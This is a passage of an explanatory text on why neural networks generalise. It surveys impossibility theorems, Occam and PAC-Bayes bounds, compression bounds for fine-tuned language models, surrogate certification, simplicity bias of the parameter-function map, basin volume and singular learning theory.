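In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. They studied bounds that use the training sample and the trained function but no fresh data, and called such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution. No uniformly tight bound exists for a class whose VC dimension is at least 2n, where n is the number of training examples, even if some function in the class makes no errors.

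The proof returns to the coin tosses behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Take d equally likely inputs that the class shatters, and let a coin decide each label. There are two cases:

- The algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, which happens to be the correct one. Its true risk is zero.
- The algorithm picks at random among the functions that fit the sample. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so if d = 2n its true risk is about 1/4 or more.

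In both cases, anyone who looks only at the sample and the trained function finds a random-looking function with no training errors. The best compromise is to estimate the risk at 1/8, which is off by at least about 1/8 in both cases. In general, the unavoidable error is about (d − n)/4d, which approaches 1/4 for very large classes. Every estimator makes an error this large at least about half the time in one of the two cases.

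We usually know which algorithm produced the function, but Gastpar and colleagues use parity functions to show that this isn't always enough to recognise the first case. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

Suppose the inputs have three bits and an algorithm prefers parities that ignore the third. It is given two examples, 101 with label 1 and 011 with label 0. The only preferred parity that fits both is the first bit alone, so the algorithm returns it. But the parity of the second and third bits also fits both. The algorithm's risk is zero if the first rule is true and one half if the second is, and knowing exactly how the algorithm works doesn't help to decide between them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, when there are fewer examples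 than bits, for every algorithm with this kind of preference and any estimate of its risk, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14. So when an algorithm does well on part of an over-rich class, we can't always certify that it has.

Gastpar and colleagues discuss the limits of these theorems. The theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset, or apply to a held-out test set. They assume a setting in which no algorithm could learn all the distributions under consideration, and people disagree about which published bounds they cover. One could also argue that a bound only needs to be tight in the cases that matter. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for such rich classes state which distributions, or which restrictions on the algorithm, make it tight.

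The true risk can sometimes be estimated from the training sample alone. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a learner that combines a simple classifier with a memorised list of exceptions. Suppose the company fits a threshold on its harm score to 10,000 requests and stores the correct label of every request that the threshold gets wrong. The training error is then zero, whatever the true risk is. The filter will err on new requests that the threshold gets wrong and that are not in the training sample. The company can estimate how common these are by counting the training requests that the threshold gets wrong and that appear in the sample exactly once. If there are 500 of them, the estimate is 500/10,000, or 5%.

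The estimate relies on the fact that a request which appears once would have been new if the company had left it out. Feldman and colleagues prove that the estimate's average squared error is at most of order d·ln(n/d)/n, where d is the VC dimension of the simple classifier's class. The guarantee holds even when the memorised part is as large as the sample. They also give examples of other learners whose risk no method can estimate consistently.

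### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that these phenomena did not require a new theory. In his view, they puzzled people because bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity become looser as the range of functions a learner could choose grows. Other long-standing bounds, such as those based on PAC-Bayes or description length, instead use a preference among functions that is fixed in advance, and their penalty is smaller the more weight that preference gives to the chosen function. The size of the class then does not loosen the bound, as long as training ends at a function that the preference favours.

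Wilson reproduces the puzzles with much simpler models. One is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ adds 1,024 times as much to the penalty as a constant term of the same size. The polynomial uses high powers only when fitting the data requires them, so it describes smooth patterns well but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that long predates the deep-learning boom, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels. It fits all the training labels, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the share of random labels grows. Wilson also traces double descent to work by Opper and others in 1989.

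Unlike the capacity of the class, a measure that depends on the function found can distinguish correct labels from random ones. In the model with private weights, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 0.9 if all ten labels are correct, 6.7 if two are wrong, and 10 if the labels have no relation to the watch-list word, even though the class is the same in all three cases. For real networks, Wilson cites a 2017 calculation by Dziugaite and Roy in which a PAC-Bayes bound was informative for a network trained on MNIST but vacuous for one trained on a noisy version of it.

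Wilson agrees with Zhang and colleagues that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain these results. He also accepts that the alternatives were not widely known, and that informative bounds for large, ordinarily trained networks became visible only around 2022. He concedes that deep networks remain poorly understood in many ways. Researchers do not yet know why larger networks tend to reach more compressible solutions, and they have only begun to work out how size affects which solutions training tends to produce. Networks also learn their own features unusually well, and a single type of network works across very different kinds of data.

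Wilson argues convincingly that statistical learning theory as a whole has not failed, but he leaves part of the original question open. His bounds explain why a network that compresses well will generalise, but they do not predict that training will find such a network. Finding out requires training one and measuring how well it compresses. The first theorem of Gastpar and colleagues also applies to his bounds, since they use only the sample, the trained function and a preference fixed in advance. They can be valid for every distribution but tight only for some, so how much they guarantee for a real network depends on how well the chosen preference suits the data.

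## How tight are the best guarantees for large models?

The simplest bound that Wilson defends needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound that divides the permitted failure probability δ unequally. The company can divide δ among individual functions, just as structural risk minimisation divides it among classes.

### A separate charge for each model

Suppose the company fixes a code that writes every possible filter as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Let C(f) be the length of the string for the filter f. The numbers 2^(−C(f)) then add up to at most 1, even if the list of filters is infinite. The bound follows in three steps:

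1. Give each filter f the share δ · 2^(−C(f)).
2. For a fixed f, Hoeffding's inequality in one direction says that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to the share of f and solve for ε.
3. Add up the shares. By the union bound, the chance that any filter breaks its own margin is at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every filter satisfies

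R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (C(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the Occam bound, named after William of Ockham, who preferred simple explanations. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.2 points for a filter that takes 10 bits to describe, 6.0 points for 100 bits and 18.7 points for 1,000 bits. As a rule of thumb, a ten-point margin requires about 35 examples per bit of description.

The margin depends on the length of a function's description, not on the number of functions in the class, so two functions from the same class can have very different margins. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a network fitted 50,000 random labels in ten classes. Each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so barring an extremely unlikely coincidence, a code fixed in advance needs about 166,000 bits to describe a function that fits them all. The margin is then 107 points. A network of the same design that has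 learned the true labels may have a much shorter description, which would make its margin smaller.

Like Solomonoff's prior, the code gives each filter a weight of 2^(−C(f)). Conversely, any prior P gives each filter a description length of log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so the bound expresses an inductive bias as a number of bits for each filter. The prior doesn't have to be correct, because the bound holds for every distribution of requests. If the company picks an unsuitable vocabulary for its code, the filter that fits the data will have a long description and so a wide margin, but the margin will still be valid.

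The company must fix the code before it sees the data. Otherwise it could memorise the sample and design a code that describes the result in one bit. If it wants to try ten codes and keep the best, it can list them beforehand and use four extra bits to record which one it chose.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a language model as the prior, weighting each prompt by the probability the model assigned to its wording. They wanted a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech in online comments. The question "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 57 bits to encode on its own, but only 39 if the language model is first given a sentence saying that the task is hate-speech detection.

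A search that minimised the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which took 25 bits to encode. Its test error was 11%, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 47% with 90% confidence. A search for training accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, which took 120 bits to encode. It made fewer training errors, but its test error was 14%, and its bound was 95% even after an adjustment for the number of examples. These bounds are loose because the searches used at most a few hundred labelled comments, but they show that a well-chosen prior can make a bound informative when data are scarce.

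### The PAC-Bayes bound

An exact description of a neural network is wasteful if small changes to its weights make no difference to its answers. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a whole distribution of models. The company fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data. After training, it picks any distribution Q, called the posterior, and each prediction comes from a model drawn at random from Q. Bazinet and colleagues state the standard form, which McAllester proved in 2003 and Maurer tightened in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

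average of R(h) ≤ average of R̂(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both averages are over models h drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that P considered unlikely.

The proof has the same ingredients as the Occam bound, with one new step in place of the union bound:

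1. For any fixed h, the average of exp(2n(R(h) − R̂(h))²) over random samples is at most 2√n.
2. P does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds if we also average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the actual sample is at most 2√n/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any quantity φ(h), the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. This holds for every Q at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.
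4. Take φ(h) = 2n(R(h) − R̂(h))². Its average under Q is then at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

If Q puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same term as in the Occam bound. Spreading Q out reduces the divergence. Suppose the prior treats 1,024 values of a weight as equally likely, and 256 of them work equally well. If Q picks one of those values, the divergence is 10 bits, but if Q is spread evenly over all 256, it is only log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits.

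For neural networks, P and Q are often normal distributions around two settings of the weights, w₀ and w. If both have the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². With 50,000 examples and weights that have moved a distance of 50σ, the margin is about 11 points, however many weights the network has. A larger σ reduces the divergence but adds more noise to the weights, which may raise the training error. The bound is therefore tightest for networks whose training error stays low after random changes to their weights, a property related to the sharpness measure that did best in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

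However, the guarantee covers a randomised predictor. It bounds the average risk of models drawn from Q, but does not directly cover the single network at Q's centre.

### From digits to language models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They added random noise to the weights and adjusted its size and centre to make the bound on the noisy network's error as small as possible. The bound was 16.1%, while the measured error was 3.4%.

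Language models brought a new difficulty because Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit. Their usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word), which has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues solved this by mixing a model's predictions with a share α of uniform guessing. With V possible tokens, the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits, which is 16.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.5.

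Lotfi and colleagues also had to find models with short descriptions. They did this by restricting training to a few combinations of the weights and rounding the results, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that this compression substantially degrades the language model.

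In 2025 Finzi and colleagues derived a bound for compute-optimal models, which get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation and train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They counted each token as an example, which gives far more examples than counting documents. Tokens in a text are not independent, so Finzi and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. The bound therefore covers newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training text, which is a narrower guarantee than one about new documents. As these models grow, the number of parameters per token stays the same, but the loss varies less and rounding the weights harms performance less, so the bound gets tighter.

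### Reinforcement learning on a four-billion-parameter model

Developers now often improve a language model's reasoning by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems and training makes successful answers more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derived bounds for models trained this way, which they describe as the first at the scale of billions of parameters. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters.

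The first problem was that such a model answers at random. It scores each possible next token, then draws one with odds that depend on the scores. Zhu and colleagues used the Gumbel-max trick, a known method equivalent to this draw, which adds a particular kind of random noise to each score and takes the token with the highest total. The noise has the same distribution for every model, so they could treat it as part of the data, like the prompts. Given a prompt and the noise, each model's answer is fixed, so the Occam argument applies.

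Let A(h) be the true accuracy of the model h on new prompts, and Â(h) its measured accuracy on m training prompts with s answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

A(h) ≥ Â(h) − (1 + 1/√s) · √( (C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The term 2 ln C(h) pays for marking where the description ends, and 1/√s accounts for the random choice of answers.

The second problem was to make C(h) small. It counts only the bits needed to get from Qwen3.5-4B to the new model, because the original four billion parameters were fixed in advance and cost nothing. Even so, an ordinary fine-tuning update is far too long. The formula places no restriction on how anyone finds h, so Zhu and colleagues searched with a large update and then compressed what it had learned:

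1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a set of smaller matrices added to them.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities supplied a training signal for every token. The student's adapter had only 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 places, 3,984 in all, which fixed random matrices turned into changes to the full weights.
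3. They rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels and compressed the list. The description also includes the values of the five levels and four bits for the choice of how many levels to use, 84 bits in total.

The maths student takes 7,726 bits to describe, less than one kilobyte. The main term of its margin, with 456,285 training prompts, is

√( 7,726 × ln 2 / (2 × 456,285) ) ≈ 0.077.

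On average, the students' updates were 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. An update that many times as long as the maths student's would give a main term of about 9.3, or 930 percentage points.

To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts, with 64 answers to each, instead of on all of them. This adds about 2.2 points to the margin. Putting their code lengths into the full formula with δ = 0.05 gives:

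| Domain | Training prompts | Description length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These margins agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between each student's measured and guaranteed accuracy. The programming and general-knowledge students have shorter descriptions because more than 80% of their numbers ended up at a single level near zero. For database queries, the large number of prompts makes up for the longer description.

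In all four domains, the students' guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's measured accuracy. So at least part of their improvement on the training prompts must carry over to new prompts from the same source. After compression, the students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' score. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average. Even the smallest standard LoRA update to Qwen3.5-4B gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

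The formula also assumes that the original model did not depend on the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues used public datasets, so this assumption would be false if Qwen's developers had already trained the model on some of the same problems. An update of less than a kilobyte cannot store the answers to 456,285 problems, but it could make the model better at using answers it had memorised earlier, and the bound does not account for that effect.

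### Certifying a network without changing it

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers the compressed student, not the more accurate teacher. Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify a network as it is, by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. If the network f gets an example wrong and the surrogate h gets it right, the two must have given different answers. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree).

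An Occam or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the second, because checking whether two models agree doesn't require knowing the right answer. For instance, the company could run its current filter and a tiny one on 10,000 unreviewed requests and count how often they disagree.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST and a larger network, ResNet18, for CIFAR-10. They held back about a fifth of the data to measure disagreement. All the bounds below hold with 99% confidence:

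| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound from the size of its weights | 310 million % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Bound through a compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound through a PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound through a surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

The surrogate bounds are far tighter than older bounds, but they are still loose on CIFAR-10. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 15% and a bound of 20%. Its disagreement with the original network adds another 15 points, so the bound for the original network is 35%.

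Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way on half of the training data. They then computed the bound on the other half, and its complexity term covered only a later adjustment of about 0.03 kilobytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate was similar, with a divergence of only 1.6 from a prior that they had trained on 60% or 70% of the data. In both cases, most of the learning happened on data that wasn't used to compute the bound, so the rest of the data worked almost like a test set. The best result in the table comes from an actual test-set bound, since Bazinet and colleagues trained its surrogate on a random subset and tested it on the remaining examples.

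The method is most useful when labels are expensive or when the question is whether two models behave alike. Bazinet and colleagues also took language models that classify product reviews and compared each with a version whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. With the better rounding method for each model, they could guarantee that rounding changed the error rate by no more than about two percentage points. This guarantee required no labels and no informative bound on either version's error rate.

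### What do these bounds add to a held-out test?

If the company has labelled examples to spare, a simple test is much tighter than any of these bounds. With 4,096 held-out prompts and 95% confidence, the one-sided margin is

√( ln 20 / (2 × 4,096) ) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 points. That is less than a fifth of the margin for Zhu and colleagues' maths student, and it would use less than 1% of the maths prompts. It would also apply to the teacher, which is more accurate, with no need for distillation or rounding. For CIFAR-10, the roughly 9,000 images that Bazinet and colleagues used without labels would, with labels, put the original network's error at no more than about 7.4%, if it made the same share of errors on them as on the test set.

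The compression bounds have two practical advantages over held-out bounds. They let a developer train on every example, which matters when examples are scarce, although the bounds are also weakest then. They also stay valid however often the developer looks at the training data and changes the model, whereas a held-out bound can become invalid if the developer changes the model in response to the held-out results. But a developer with hundreds of thousands of prompts can easily set aside a few thousand for a single final test.

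The main reason to compute these bounds is to help explain why a model generalises. A held-out test can show that the maths student is accurate on new problems, but its margin would be the same whatever the reason for that accuracy. The compression bound points to a reason. The update contains about one bit for every 59 training prompts, so it is too short to hold separate answers and must consist mostly of changes that help with many problems at once.

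Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal draw the same distinction in defence of their own bound. They accept that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to a finished language model gives a tighter result, but object that this treats the model as a black box. They wanted to connect generalisation to the features that a model uses internally. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They pass the model's activity through this dictionary, restrict it to a pool of P out of M features, and add a penalty to the bound for the choice of pool. There are C(M, P) possible pools, so the finite-class bound applies.

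With 70,000 text sequences for evaluation, the bounds were better than uniform guessing for both models they tested:

| Model | Loss with the restricted dictionary | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

These numbers don't support the explanation very well. The pool for GPT-2 contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, so there is hardly any compression. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the logarithm of the number of pools with a formula that gives about 24,600. Directly counting the ways to leave out 177 features gives a logarithm of about 1,050, which would reduce the penalty from 7 bits to 1.4. The reported penalty therefore reflects a loose approximation more than the complexity of GPT-2. Both the language model and the dictionary were also complete before the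 evaluation data arrived. The bound describes how well they do on those data, but it doesn't explain how the language model learned from its training text to predict new text well.

Zhu and colleagues' bound is a better explanation because it counts everything the student learned from the training prompts. But it does not explain the abilities of the original Qwen model. The short update works only because Qwen's earlier training had produced a model that a small change could greatly improve. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown the same degree of compression without loss of accuracy in the much larger models that companies usually deploy.

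Zhu and colleagues also state that their bounds "apply only when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution". A held-out test on prompts from the same source has the same limit. If the company has labelled examples from the new setting, it can use a second bound they prove, which has no term for description length and so amounts to an ordinary test on the new data.

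## What inductive biases do neural networks have?

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds a model with a short description when so many others fit the data. Suppose the chatbot filter receives seven yes-or-no facts about each request. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible requests and 2¹²⁸ ways to label them. If reviewers label half of the requests, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ labellings still fit, and nearly all of them get roughly half of the other requests wrong.

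When a network fits the labels, the optimiser, the architecture and any earlier training data can all influence which of these functions it computes. Researchers have also proposed a more basic source of bias, the map from parameters to functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. The architecture fixes this map, but experiments can partly separate the map's effect from the optimiser's.

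### Drawing weights at random

A small filter shows how unevenly parameter settings can map to rules. It receives two facts, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and blocks a request if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them never block anything and four block everything. The other eleven each compute a different rule, such as "block if both facts are true". A random setting therefore gives a constant rule 59% of the time, though only two of the 16 possible rules are constant.

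Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the same effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

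1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws give little information about functions rarer than one in ten billion.

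The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv score, which is related to file compression and is low when a function's list of 128 outputs keeps repeating the same patterns. The probabilities stayed below a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity score and the constants a and b depend on the network. The limit comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. That theory does not prove that a map is biased, only that any strong bias must favour simple outputs. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave a similar picture.

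### How strong does the preference have to be?

A correlation between probability and simplicity does not show that the bias towards simple functions makes networks generalise. Testing that requires changing the bias and measuring the effect on generalisation, but in ReLU networks the bias hardly changes with the spread of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. When the random weights have a large standard deviation σ, these networks become chaotic and their preference for simple functions weakens.

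Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

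Surprisingly, the σ = 8 network was still heavily biased towards simplicity. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That was not enough, because the number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows like 2ᴷ. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), all the functions at that level together have a probability proportional to

2ᴷ · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

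With α = 1 the two effects cancel, and a random draw is equally likely to land at any level of complexity. With α = 0.8, a draw is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to land at a level 100 bits higher, so nearly every draw gives a complicated function. The σ = 1 network was close to α = 1.

The training data then rule out functions that don't fit them. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 1 in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied probabilities of this kind by the network's initial bias towards each level of complexity, and the result closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be.

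They also ran a version in which they discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Once this cap was higher than the target's complexity, raising it further steadily increased the uniform learner's error but barely affected the σ = 1 network.

The evidence from real images is less direct. As the theory predicts, networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also made more test errors as σ rose. But Mingard and colleagues could not repeat the full calculation on systems this large, so they rely on the systems' resemblance to the small ones.

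### Bad solutions close to the optimiser's path

Training can avoid bad solutions even when some are nearby. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* for a small network that had to separate two classes of points arranged in a "swiss roll" spiral. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data.

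From each saved point they then searched for bad solutions, using a "poisoned" loss that is low when the network is right on the training data and wrong on other examples from the same distribution. Close to every saved point, they found weights with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, two copies of a larger network reached 100% training accuracy, but the one trained normally scored 97.1% on the test and the one trained with the poisoned loss scored 28.2%.

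So bad solutions are close by, but it took a search designed to find them. Huang and colleagues explain this by the volume of the basin around each solution, the region in which the training loss stays below 0.1. They measured each basin by moving away from the solution in 3,000 random directions until the loss rose above 0.1. For the house numbers, the basins around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones.

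Such numbers are possible because weight space has so many dimensions. One network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights. If one of its basins is 10% narrower than another in every direction, its volume is smaller by a factor of 0.9²⁶⁹⁷²², or about 10⁻¹²³⁰⁰. A modest difference in width therefore makes the narrower basin almost impossible to hit by chance.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeated the poisoning on parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poisoned basins were typically much smaller, even when the mislabelled examples added only about 3% to the training data. The exact volumes are less reliable than the finding that poisoned basins are smaller, because a few thousand directions are a small sample of so large a space, and rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the volume without changing the function. Huang and colleagues leave open how to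 define volume properly.

### How much does the optimiser contribute?

If volume explains most of the effect, then a method that ignores gradients should also find solutions that generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method they call guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. On small training sets, the networks it found had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by SGD.

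Chiang and colleagues had to use tiny training sets, with between 2 and 32 images from two classes, and a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights. If each guess had an even chance of getting each label right, it would fit 16 images once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. For up to 1,000 images, they used searches that change the weights step by step without computing gradients. These searches are more practical, but they have their own biases, so they are weaker evidence about volume alone.

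Nobody can run guess-and-check on a large dataset, but it is possible to prove theorems about it. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks uniformly among all the weights, within a fixed range, that fit the data. They assume that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, already explains the data, and that the learner uses a much larger one, W units wide and D layers deep. The error then shrinks roughly like

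wdWD / n.

A huge number of weight settings make a large network compute the same function as a small one. In a layer 1,000 units wide, a small network of 10 units needs particular values for only the 10,000 weights that lead into its own units. The layer's other 990,000 weights can be almost anything, as long as the units they feed don't affect the output. A complicated function constrains many more weights, so it takes up much less of the volume of weight space. If the large network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and the small one is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, the learner needs a few hundred thousand examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the large network's VC dimension is around a hundred million.

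The result tolerates only a small share of wrong labels. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of order Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is therefore vacuous unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

Other experiments show that the optimiser does matter. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compared SGD with guess-and-check on networks of different sizes. As the networks got wider, SGD found solutions that generalised better, and the architecture could not explain the improvement. Both methods did worse as the networks got deeper, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline.

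Whether SGD reaches a solution that generalises well also depends on where it starts. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), networks first learned random labels for the training images and then the true ones. From that starting point, SGD reached solutions that fit the true labels perfectly but generalised badly, even though the data, architecture and optimiser were the same as usual.

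It seems most likely that the map from parameters to functions explains why networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser strongly affects how well they do. Mingard and colleagues make a similar distinction. They find that SGD and random sampling agree to a first approximation, but expect the optimiser to matter for how networks learn useful features from large datasets.

### When a simpler but less accurate solution wins

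Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, expresses the argument about volume as a formula. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning with a prior over the weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to explain how learning can favour a less accurate solution over a more accurate one.

Take one solution and the settings near it. The reasoning has three steps:

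1. After n examples, Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of a setting by exp(−n × its average loss). Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the solution's loss therefore lose most of their share.
2. The volume of settings within a small distance ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ. If k weights all matter, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the region is a ball of radius √ε with a volume proportional to ε^(k/2), and λ = k/2. If some weights have no effect, or can compensate for one another, λ is smaller.
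3. Putting ε = 1/n gives a volume of n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is λ log n.

The total is the free energy of the solution:

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is its average loss on the data. Solutions with a lower free energy are more probable, and a difference of F between two solutions means odds of e^F. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity.

Suppose the filter could settle on a simple rule with a loss of 0.21 and λ = 10, or on an accurate rule with a loss of 0.20 and λ = 30:

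| Examples | Free energy, simple rule | Free energy, accurate rule | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 279 | 407 | simple |
| 10,000 | 2,192 | 2,276 | simple |
| 100,000 | 21,115 | 20,345 | accurate |

The accurate rule becomes more likely than the simple one once n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which here is 20/0.01 = 2,000. That happens at about 19,800 examples. The switch is abrupt. Between about 18,800 and 20,800 examples, the odds go from several thousand to one in favour of the simple rule to several thousand to one against it.

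Real networks learn by SGD, which is not Bayesian updating, and the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when n is small. But there is some evidence that the formula still describes training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others on transformers trained to infer a linear relation from a few examples in their input. The networks first approached a general method that works for any such relation, and later moved to a more complex solution that had memorised the relations in the training set. The general method had a lower estimated λ. The formula predicts this order if more training steps act like more data.

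### Simple for a network

These measures can disagree with what a person would call simple. Huang and colleagues showed this with a problem in which points of one class lie inside a circle and points of the other lie outside it. Networks learned the circle when the gap between the classes was wide. With a narrow gap, the circle still separated the classes, but networks drew irregular boundaries around individual points. A circle that passes very close to many points misclassifies some of them after a small change to the weights, so it occupies little volume in weight space, even though it is easy to describe.

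Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that standard networks trained on ImageNet photographs rely heavily on texture. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people mostly answered "cat" and the networks mostly answered "elephant". When the researchers repainted the training images in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the same type of network learned to use shape. The preference for texture therefore came from the data as well as the architecture.

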